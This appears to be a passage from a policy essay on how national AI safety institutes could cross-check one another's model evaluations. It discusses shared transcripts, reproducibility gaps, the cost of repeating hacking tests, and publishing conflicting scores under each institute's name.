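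Secrecy is the main obstacle to having a neutral institute lead the assessment. A neutral institute may not get access to a closed model, and the home institute may be the only one with clearance to use classified tasks. The neutral institute could still lead on the unclassified tasks and state which parts of the assessment it had not seen.

### Shared transcripts

An institute that shares its transcripts lets others rescore the runs without paying to repeat them, and helps them find ordinary mistakes. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format for storing results answer by answer, and uses it to compare the team's own runs of three models on fourteen benchmarks with official records. The comparison revealed empty or cut-off answers and differences in scoring. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different questions because the rows of data were in a different order, which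 the total scores alone would not have shown.

Most published results don't include enough detail for others to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 reported results on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, and found that 98% lacked at least one piece of information needed to reproduce them.

Transcripts of dangerous-capability tests are harder to share than answers to quiz questions, because a leak could help attackers or spoil the test. Partners could read the transcripts in a secure room instead of receiving copies, or rescore a random tenth of them. The institute that produced the transcripts shouldn't choose the sample. Rescoring can't detect a half-hearted attempt to elicit a foreign model's capabilities, because the transcripts would accurately record a poor run. Another institute has to test the model to catch that.

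### The cost of repeating the tests

UK AISI puts the cost of a short hacking task with Opus 4.5 at $12.50. At that price, three institutes could each run two models on 2,180 tasks for a total of about $164,000, though harder tasks would cost more. Finding that many good tasks may be harder than paying for the runs, so pairing and repeated attempts matter.

Institutes could not feasibly run long simulated attacks thousands of times. Britain and the United States made only ten attempts per model when they assessed Kimi K3. Even if institutes compared the average number of steps completed, they would probably find only very large biases.

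Even projects that exist to reproduce benchmarks limit their testing to save money. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that contributors often check their work on a random subset of the data, either 10–20% of it or as much as $100 will buy. They aim to match the original score within 5%, and often have to investigate larger differences because the benchmark's makers didn't publish their exact settings. Honest differences in set-up can therefore be as large as the favouritism that institutes would be looking for.

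### Publishing disagreement

Each institute's score should appear under the institute's name, with its uncertainty, even when the scores conflict. Before testing, members would agree to this and to the rules that measurement laboratories use for odd results and withdrawals.

Governments could reasonably worry that journalists would report "America favours its own models by 6 points" and leave out the margin of error. Pooling results would help, because a dozen small crossed tests over two years might show a consistent pattern that no single test could. New institutes could take part anonymously at first, as new laboratories can in pilot studies.

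The harder problem is that an institute may fear losing access to future models if it publishes a higher hacking score for an American model than the American institute did. If every institute sent its scores to the organiser by a fixed date and the organiser published them together, an institute would at least not have to decide, after seeing the American score, whether to contradict it.
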